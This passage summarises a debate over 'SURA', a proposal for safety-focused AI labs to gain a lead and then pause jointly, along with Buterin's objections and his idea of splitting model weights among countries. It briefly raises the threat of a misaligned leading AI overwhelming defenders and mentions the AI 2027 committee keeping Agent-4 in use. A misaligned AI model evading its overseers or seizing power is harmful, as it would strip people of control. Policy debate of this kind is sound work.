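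Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would prefer a global pause, but proposes a fallback in case there is no international agreement. Companies that take alignment seriously would get ahead, stop together for as long as their joint lead allowed, whether two months or six, and spend that time on safety research with very advanced AI. Kokotajlo thinks defenders probably couldn't survive a six-month lead if the leading AI were misaligned, whereas Alexander wants the careful companies to have as long a lead as possible.

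Buterin (2026) objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist race, because each group believes it is the good one and must therefore hurry. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) summarises his worry that if several laboratories adopted the plan, each would come to see the others' progress as a threat. He would rather distribute defensive tools widely, and also suggests physically dividing a model's weights among several countries so that no single organisation has the whole model.

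Dividing the weights would reduce the speed that Alexander's plan depends on, and several governments would have to agree first. But that plan requires the leading company to know that its AI is safe enough to help with the research. In *AI 2027*, six of the ten committee members thought they could keep using Agent-4.
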